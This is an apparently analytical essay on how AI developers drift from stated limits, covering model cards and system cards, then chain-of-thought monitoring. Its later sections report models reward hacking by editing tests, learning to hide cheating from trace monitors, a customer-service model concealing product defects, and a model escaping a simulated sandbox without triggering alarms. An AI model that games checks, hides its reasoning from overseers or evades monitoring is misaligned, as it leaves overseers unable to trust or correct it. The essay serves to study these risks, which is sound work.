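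They were responding to several biased systems whose faults were discovered only after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A company that bought one of these systems would have found very little about these errors in the system's documentation.

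The proposed card has nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are anything that might affect how well the model works, such as the age of the person in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The part on intended use also lists uses to avoid, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys.

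### What an average hides

The core of the proposal is that developers report test results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups. To see why, suppose a company tests a face detector on 1,000 people and it fails on 50 of them.

| Group | People tested | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 9 | 3% |
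| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The detector has an error rate of 5% overall, 8.5% for women and 11% for darker-skinned people. It fails on one in four darker-skinned women, but this shows up only when the results are split by sex and skin colour together.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the same point with a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but missed that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

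Small groups make the statistics harder. The 95% margin of error on an error rate p, measured on n people, is roughly:

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the example, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for the whole test and 8.5 points for darker-skinned women, whose true error rate could be from about 17% to 33%. If the company had tested only 20 of these women and seen five failures, the margin would be 19 points. This is why the proposal calls for confidence intervals, and for test data that includes difficult cases as well as typical ones.

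### What a card can't do

The paper's closing discussion gave four limits. First, a card's usefulness and accuracy depended on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". Second, standardisation was unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading results, intentional or not. Third, cards were "one transparency tool among many", alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to give feedback. Fourth, a card should accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks.

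A developer would therefore drift by offering a card as proof that a model is safe, or by publishing one instead of doing the review. Omissions are harder to call drift, because Mitchell and colleagues allowed a lot of flexibility. Developers could tailor the sections to the model and its readers. They didn't have to reveal proprietary training methods, and if they couldn't describe their training data in full, they could give basic details such as how it was distributed over groups.

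### What developers fill in

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, adopted model cards and published guidelines for writing them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had a card, or 42.8% (they also give the figure as 44.2%, which doesn't match their counts). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

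The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

We can learn little about the original proposal from the 2.0% for environmental impact, because that section was added later and isn't one of the nine parts. Software also wrote about 85% of the environmental impact sections. The figures for limitations and evaluation matter more, since users need those sections to decide whether a model is suitable. Developers who did report results tended to give one figure for a whole test set. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed improper uses. After allowing for the type of model, Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with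 a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

Most of the 100 most popular models on the site had no limitations section that the keyword search could find. Such a search can miss a caveat under an unusual heading. Many models on the site are small experiments that nobody else uses, but that can't explain the result for the most popular ones.

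The researchers also tested whether better cards make a difference. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes and ran to about 600 words. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards stayed as they were. The estimate of the effect is a difference between two differences:

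effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models)

For 16 cards uploaded in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. For 26 cards uploaded a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. That is possible, but the evidence for an effect still comes from only 16 models. Downloads are also an odd measure of success, because model cards are partly meant to put people off unsuitable models, and a card that does this well might reduce downloads.

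In a smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 requirements from sources that included 26 AI ethics guidelines, then checked which ones the 2018 model card framework and ten cards covered. The framework covered 20. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 between them, and five cards for models trending on Hugging Face covered 11. All ten discussed the quality of the training or test data, process or results. They contained almost no information on fairness, although fairness was the main reason for inventing model cards.

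Ten cards are too few to represent a whole website. Many of the 43 requirements also come from guidelines newer than the 2018 paper, so failing to meet all of them isn't drift. It is more useful to compare the cards with the framework itself. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat cards as marketing, but they also partly blame the framework, which left ethical considerations vague and placed them near the end.

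Hugging Face has since offered a tool that prompts authors for each part. A sparse card doesn't in itself breach the four limits, but a reader who takes a card's existence alone as a sign of openness has overlooked the first limit.

### One warning and what became of it

The 2018 paper includes two sample cards. One describes a classifier from Perspective, a service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Google's sister company Jigsaw had developed it for online discussions. Under intended use, the card lists helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments, followed by the warning "Not intended for fully automated moderation."

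The test results on the same card show that the first version of the classifier performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". The fifth version did much better, but the test used artificial sentences built from templates, which, according to the card's caveats, cover only a small set of very specific comments.

Researchers soon began using Perspective to test language models. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues had models continue about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, 25 times each, and scored the results with Perspective. This became a common test. The warning doesn't apply directly, because testing a model isn't moderation. Gehman and colleagues also acknowledged that such classifiers are biased against minorities.

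Filtering comes closer to the fully automated moderation that the card warned against. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective scores to remove toxic documents from training data and to block toxic output. Nobody can check each decision at that scale, although the text comes from a web archive rather than from people waiting for their comments to appear. The filtered models scored better on the automatic test but became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After the strongest filtering, human raters often disagreed with Perspective about the outputs it still scored as toxic.

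This departed from the card's intended use, and the card's results made that kind of harm foreseeable. The DeepMind researchers handled the departure well, though, because they measured the damage and published it. A developer who copied the filter after 2021 without checking for the same damage would have less excuse.

Jigsaw kept updating Perspective, so the same text could receive different scores in different years. Researchers who compared new scores with old published ones were treating the classifier as if it hadn't changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the models on a widely used leaderboard with a newer version, and their ranking changed. Mitchell and colleagues had already compared two versions of the classifier to show how drastically a model can change, and had argued that each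 new release needs an updated card.

### A card of 212 pages

The developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which share little with the 2018 examples beyond the word "card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, was published on 1 September 2026 and is 212 pages long. Its executive summary is four pages, at least twice the length of a whole card under the original proposal.

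| Part of the 2018 card | What the Fable 5.1 card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Versions, release date and safeguards |
| Intended use | Many kinds of work; a separate usage policy lists prohibited uses |
| Factors | Language, type of harm, and whether the model runs with its usual product instructions |
| Metrics | An explanation for each test, often with a margin of error |
| Evaluation data | A description for each test, although many of the test sets are private |
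| Training data | One paragraph on the kinds of source and how Anthropic filtered and collected them |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for many tests; the main bias and language tests have only overall figures |
| Ethical considerations | No part with this name, but long sections on misuse, bias and the model's own welfare |
| Caveats and recommendations | Caveats throughout, including a section on blind spots in an alignment test |

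Most of the extra pages cover risks that the 2018 paper didn't discuss. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. The alignment assessment, which checks for behaviour such as deceiving users or evading oversight, takes up 49 pages.

The part on training data has hardly grown. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but omits the basic figures on groups that the 2018 paper suggested as a minimum. *Behold Mythos!* lists the earlier Claude Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary of the next card, from November.

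Reporting of results by group has declined most. On a test of knowledge in 42 languages, from French to Yoruba and Chichewa, Anthropic reports an average of 94.0%. The average would be the same if 41 languages scored 95% and one scored 53%. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but a Yoruba speaker can't find out by how much. The company also tested harmful requests in seven languages and gives one overall rate of safe responses, 94.67% for the model without its usual product instructions. It says which subjects, chiefly illegal drugs, caused most of the decline from an earlier model, but not whether any language did worse.

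The card's test of demographic bias includes questions such as which of two people at a book club, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. When the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown", and the model answered all such questions correctly. When the text did contain the answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time. Each figure combines results for age, race, gender, disability and social class. The test is also narrower than the testing proposed in the 2018 paper. It checks whether the model applies stereotypes to people in a story, and can't show whether the model serves old and young users equally well.

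### Whether the long card is a reasoned adaptation

Defenders of the long card can point to the 2018 paper, which allowed authors to tailor the sections. Both of its sample cards describe models that do one job. For a smile detector, it is fairly clear what to measure and which groups to compare. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and controls a computer, so it has no single error rate to break down. Its users are mostly anonymous, so comparing results by age or race is harder than with a set of labelled photographs. And if a model can help someone make a weapon, it endangers everyone, not mainly one group of users.

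The long card also stays within some of the original limits better than a short one could. Mitchell and her co-workers wanted a review of benefits and risks to come before the card. Much of a system card reports such a review, at least of the risks, so outsiders can see some of the reasoning. The card also covers adversarial testing by outside companies, which the 2018 paper had recommended alongside cards.

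Some of what Anthropic disclosed in September was unflattering. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It also called one manipulation test inconclusive because the test had become too easy. In other cards, developers have disclosed errors in their own training. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 opens with a list of corrections made two days after publication.

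The system card still depends on its author's integrity. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and decided what to publish. A longer card gives critics more to check, but it also lets a developer put an unfavorable result where readers may miss it.

Length is a problem for readers too. The 2018 paper was written for a wide audience, including policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who could use the card to seek redress. Few of them will read 212 pages. Even specialists skip parts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the 319-page June card, says that at that length you eventually have to skip over various things. A good summary helps, but most readers then depend on the developer to choose what goes into it.

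There is a strong case that developers were adapting model cards when they added material, but a weak one for what they dropped. Tests for weapons and deception respond to a real change in what models can do. But the difficulty of measuring results by group doesn't explain the missing language scores, because Anthropic must already have had 42 of them to calculate the average. Publishing them would have taken only one more table. Because the section that reports the average gives no reason for leaving them out, their absence is an omission rather than an adaptation.

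### Cards that came late or not at all

A card is also of little use to people who have to choose a model before the card is published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in March 2025 without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that a report and model cards were "forthcoming", but there was still no card a week later. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

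Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Six pages is generous by the standard of 2018, and the complaint was mainly about missing safety information, which Google had planned to publish separately. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and further regular reports on dangerous capabilities. A short card with longer reports behind it is sensible, and arguably closer to the original proposal than one enormous document, but it works only if the reports are published while people still need them. The longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have come out in late June.

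In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. Google and other companies had pledged at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The lawmakers objected to the delay in reporting and the lack of detail on external testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model.

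Part of the dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, even as a preview. This is also the more natural reading of the 2018 proposal, which was meant to help users understand a model before they used it. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, now dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card "Updated 27 June 2025", so someone who consulted only the list wouldn't know that an earlier card existed or that it was late.

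OpenAI released its Deep Research model weeks before the system card, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That reasoning shows how much the purpose of a card had changed. A model weaker than its predecessors may not need a card meant to warn the world about new dangers. It would still need one under the 2018 proposal, because a business deciding whether to use GPT-4.1 has to know where it fails.

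Disclosure across the industry has not improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. They had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

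### From promises to legal duties

The pledges that Google was accused of breaking were voluntary. California has since replaced part of this voluntary system with a law requiring developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google would probably have broken it by publishing its model card three weeks late, although the company might have argued that a preview is not a deployment.

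The required contents restore a little of the original card. Developers must state a model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic now refers in its system card to a separate framework that explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules.

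New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A safety framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so it doesn't replace a card for a particular model.

The European Union relies more on non-public disclosure. Under the AI Act, most of the technical documentation for a general-purpose model goes to regulators on request, or to companies that build the model into their own products. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, the subject that system cards cover most briefly. Regulators' access to the full documentation partly addresses the 2018 worry about integrity. But none of these three laws requires developers to publish results by group.

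## Reasoning traces: a rule against grading them, and how it was broken

Once a model is in use, its developers need to catch problems that the tests in its system card missed, and one of the best ways is to read its reasoning traces. A second AI model, called a monitor, can read the traces and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or have a person check it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

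Traces help with this only while they reflect what the model is about to do. A model rewarded for traces that look good may learn to write them regardless of what it does next. The usual rule is therefore to grade a model's answers and actions but not its traces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken this rule by accident.

### Why a model's notes are worth reading

Models write down their reasoning partly because they have to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can't flow back down to the lower ones, so a model can build on them at length only by writing them out as text and feeding that text back in at the bottom layer.

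If a model can do at most three steps of arithmetic in one pass through its layers, it needs four passes to solve a problem that takes twelve steps in a row, and it has to write down at least three intermediate results. Someone who reads those results can follow the calculation. Severe misbehaviour, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably takes a lot of planning too, and for now much of that planning would have to appear in the trace.

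Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This habit is useful but less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks.

Reasoning traces are usually readable because models learned language from human text. They can also be surprisingly frank, because developers normally reward a reasoning model only for its final answer in the last stage of training, which does little to make the trace look respectable. Models that were about to cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their traces.

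### What happened when researchers graded the traces

The main experiment behind the rule comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes watching one of the company's most advanced models while it trained on programming tasks. The model had to change software so that it passed a set of tests. It found two ways to pass without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task.

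The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating. When GPT-4o saw only the model's actions and final output, it caught 60% of the instances of these two cheats. When it could also read the traces, it caught 95%. Its alarms looked slightly less reliable with the traces, as 77% of them matched one of the two known cheats, compared with 81% without the traces. But that measure counts an alarm about any other kind of cheating as false, so it understates how reliable GPT-4o was in both cases.

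The researchers then asked whether they could use the monitor to stop the cheating. They trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. When they did not grade the traces, the model cheated increasingly often during training, and its traces openly described the cheating. By the end, a monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all of it.

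In another version of the training, the model lost reward when the monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. At first, the model solved more tasks properly and cheated no more than the model trained without this penalty. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning its intentions in the trace. This made the monitor much less useful, and without another way to detect the cheating, the researchers might have thought they had solved the problem.

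This resembles what happens when developers train too long against a reward model. Grading the trace also makes the problem harder to notice, because the trace was the developers' best evidence of it.

Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", a slightly weaker or more expensive model in return for traces they can trust. They also listed reasons companies would be tempted to avoid it. Users like to see a model's reasoning, but a company that shows raw traces has to make sure they contain nothing dangerous or offensive. Shorter traces also cost less to produce. For the first problem, they suggested leaving the trace alone and showing users a summary written by another model.

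### What the proposers asked for

Four months later, a position paper by Korbak and colleagues turned these concerns into requests to the industry. More than half of its 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the others came from AISI, Meta, Amazon, universities and safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper didn't bind their employers.

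They asked developers of the most advanced models to do three things:

1. Develop good tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards once such tests exist.
3. Take monitorability into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Under the third request, they suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its traces became harder to monitor during training. A developer might also weigh whether to adopt a new architecture that lacks readable traces, then explain the decision in the system card.

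They described grading traces directly as one of four dangers. The others were reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, which could make traces drift away from ordinary language; indirect pressure, where training on answers also changes the traces because the same model writes both; and new architectures that let a model reason for longer without writing anything.

Neither paper contains a flat ban on grading traces. Baker and colleagues wrote that it "may be necessary" to avoid "strong optimization pressures". Korbak and colleagues accepted that a developer might be justified in supervising a model's reasoning if this made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They also listed firm commitments to protect traces in their current form as a possible drawback of their proposal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later took a similar position in a brief.

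The proposers were firmer in saying that a clean trace isn't strong evidence of safety when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though they said monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

### Anthropic's errors

The plain rule, with no exceptions for mild pressure, is easier to follow than the hedged advice in these papers, but it still proved hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three cases from Anthropic's own risk reports and system cards ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Two researchers at Redwood, an AI safety group, had co-written the position paper.

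| Model | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Training exposed traces to grading, apparently because the company hadn't settled whether to avoid this |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed traces in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A separate technical error exposed traces to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes; it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

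A commenter on Redwood's review quoted an explanation that the 8% came from office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

Redwood thought the largest error should have been easy to find. If someone had picked 100 training episodes at random and looked at exactly what the reward code received, the chance of seeing at least one affected episode would have been:

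1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which had a rate of 0.01%. Redwood acknowledged that the check is harder before a first model has finished training, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample of episodes. Redwood also guessed that many teams at Anthropic had built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it called this account speculation.

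The 8% figure measures how often the reward code could see the traces, not how strongly the traces affected the reward. A program that receives the whole transcript but checks only whether a spreadsheet is correct puts no pressure on the trace, while an AI grader that reads everything and grades on its overall impression could put a lot of pressure on it. Redwood concluded that the error significantly reduced its confidence in Mythos Preview's traces, but did not claim to have measured any damage.

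It was also fairly generous to the company. Anthropic's argument that its models were safe didn't rely much on readable traces, and Redwood assumed that the company took more care over what it did rely on. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers, guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. He suspected that the models don't distinguish sharply between trace and answer, so that training on answers changes both, and he didn't think the accidents were the main cause.

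Opus 4 is the weakest of the three cases of drift. Anthropic released it in May 2025, two months after OpenAI's experiment and two months before the position paper, so much of its training probably came before both. The later errors are clearer cases because by then five Anthropic employees had put their names to the position paper, which listed direct supervision of traces as a danger and asked developers to weigh monitorability in their training decisions. Anthropic hadn't noticed the errors and so couldn't weigh their risk, which makes this accidental drift in conditions. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic reported it.

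### OpenAI's scan of its own training

In the same review, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces out of grading. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. The company had built an automatic detector for this kind of training, run it on past runs, and found that some of its AI graders had been able to read the traces of models it had since released.

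Redwood staff saw a draft of the disclosure and published their assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the training probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. It found no measurable difference between graders' scores with and without access to the traces, and its own monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but didn't repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI graded traces deliberately. In all but one, it graded more samples than it had accidentally graded for any released model. The amounts it tried weren't enough to change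 the properties it measured.

Redwood mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining doubt was about rare events. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model mentioned wanting power, and that the grader marked it down only in those cases. The share of all attempts would be:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

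That is 15 in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). No average score would reveal it. But Redwood guessed that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, 15 in a million would be about 150 million tokens, possibly enough to teach the model to avoid mentioning the subject.

Redwood put the chance of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%. If it did happen, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning something harmful. The bigger problem would be that researchers might miss an early sign that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on its output could also inherit the suppression.

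The more a reader trusts OpenAI, the more convincing the disclosure is. Before publication, the company added information that answered Redwood's most important questions, but it kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. That scale matters a great deal for judging whether weak pressure could have had an effect. Redwood wrote that a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected the evidence in its own favour would find the case "absolutely not convincing".

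OpenAI departed only slightly from what the proposers wrote. Its own researchers had warned against strong pressure on traces, and the available evidence suggests that the pressure OpenAI applied was weak. OpenAI did break the stricter rule it was trying to follow. Redwood warned against worrying too much about that rule, because training on answers, or on the output of older models, may damage traces more than a small amount of accidental grading.

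### The dispute over Astra

An architecture that needs fewer written notes could do even more damage. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, names the reported technique as "recurrent depth". Such a model runs information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. In the earlier example, a model that could do three steps per pass might do twelve by going through those layers four times, without needing to write anything down in between.

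Greenblatt said that this, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays inside the model.) OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the report. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) described it as better at its tasks and harder to monitor.

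The dispute was partly among people who had written the position paper together, including Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, while researchers were finding that his company's model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. He also told Fortune that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' traces interpretable.

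OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that Astra was less monitorable, and said that its main protection against a misaligned model was the model's underlying alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer. The position paper had asked developers to weigh and report such a loss, not to abandon every design that caused one. OpenAI did at least part of what the paper asked, so it would be an exaggeration to call Astra a breach of it.

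Even so, the paper's requests proved rather weak where a company stood to gain a better model. A developer can meet them by publishing an honest account of what it has given up. In Europe, the developer also has to file this account with a regulator, the AI Office, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Constantin notes.

### Harder to monitor without any grading

OpenAI had been building the tests recommended in the position paper. In December 2025, it published monitorability evaluations and found that longer traces were easier to monitor and that monitors did far worse without access to traces. In March 2026, it reported that its models struggled to control what appeared in their traces. This was good news because a model that can't control its trace would have difficulty using it to mislead anyone.

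The company's next study was less encouraging. Pachocki and 14 co-workers (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at what makes a model better at solving problems without a trace, and what makes it better at controlling the trace it writes. Some changes of architecture improved the first ability. So did a lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

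perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If p is always 25%, the perplexity is 4, and if training raises p to 33%, the perplexity falls to about 3. The objective of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so the most basic way of improving a language model also makes it rely less on writing things down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve control over the trace.

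Pachocki and his co-workers, who included the position paper's first author, called both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. They still expected traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. On 5 December 2026, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence of the link with perplexity in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asked all leading developers to publish the relevant figures, as OpenAI had done.

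AISI reached a similar conclusion from outside the companies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, dated 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

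Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, but they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. The test can't show how often a model would leave content out without being told to.

The most worrying figure comes from a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, however, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so the result can't show that reasoning traces have stopped working. If anything, it is a reason to keep traces readable, since monitors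 that see only actions are catching less.

None of these changes requires anyone to grade a trace, so a company could follow the rule perfectly and still end up with a model it can't monitor by reading its traces.

### Training that makes traces more informative

There is also some evidence that the rule, taken literally, is too strict. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models on their traces in order to make them easier to monitor. They didn't reward traces for looking safe. They rewarded a trace for making the model's own answer easier to predict:

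reward = (1/L) · [ln π(o|x, z) − ln(average of π(o|x, z′))]

In this formula, x is the prompt, z the trace, o the answer and L the answer's length in tokens. The average covers every trace z′ the model wrote for the same prompt, including z. Suppose a model writes four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace but 20%, 10% and 10% after the other three. The average is 30%, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

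The researchers added a penalty for changing which answers follow a given trace, so that the model couldn't easily earn reward by giving familiar words new meanings. They also concentrated the training on the least informative traces. The training doesn't use a monitor's judgments. Two of the researchers, Bakker and Anwar (2026), say in a forum post also titled *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the method therefore avoids "training against the monitor", the step that went wrong in OpenAI's experiment.

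They tried it on models whose traces were already spoiled. One was a programming model trained to cheat while fooling a monitor. Another was a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and hide that it was doing so.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
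| Programming: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Both models misbehaved less, and the monitor caught more of the misbehaviour that remained. In the programming case, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, so the method only partly repaired the traces. Simply rewarding longer traces had little effect on what that monitor caught.

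A third model had been trained to write short traces. On a set of science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the monitorability the model had lost and kept 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24%. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of what was lost overstates the mathematics result. For models whose traces had not been spoiled, the training made it easier to predict from a partial trace whether the answer would be unsafe.

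Anwar and colleagues present this as an extra stage that could extend current protections for traces, and they don't suggest that companies start grading traces for bad intentions. They say more work is needed to find out whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The experiments used open models of up to about 120 billion parameters. The method can't help with reasoning that a model never needs to write down.

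Still, the results are evidence against a blanket ban on training that affects the trace. The danger Baker and colleagues demonstrated came from rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor. A developer that adopted Anwar's method after testing it on its own models, and published what happened, would break the simple rule but respect the reason for it.

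## What drives the drift: the six cases compared

The six cases differ in how clearly the proposers stated a limit, how clearly someone departed from it, and whether the departure was intentional. Where a case includes several possible departures, the table gives the clearest one.

| Case | Stated limit | Where | Kind of drift | Deliberate? | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
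| Learning from human preferences | Where people disagree, hire raters from the groups affected | 2020 summarisation paper | Conditions (mild) | Yes | OpenAI, which said its raters weren't representative | No harm traced to this choice |
| Helpful and Harmless dataset | Harmlessness data "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" | Footnote in the 2022 paper | Use | Unclear | Bianchi and colleagues | Later researchers repeated the imitation step; its separate effect is unknown |
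| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Don't evaluate a model with the people who trained it | 2019 paper on GPT-2 | Conditions | The launch was; ignoring the warning may not have been | OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem before launch | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Red teaming | It supports trust only if others can see that it is effective | 2020 report | Claims (weak evidence); conditions at some companies | Sometimes | Feffer and colleagues; red teamers in interviews | Companies and governments still cite it as reassurance |
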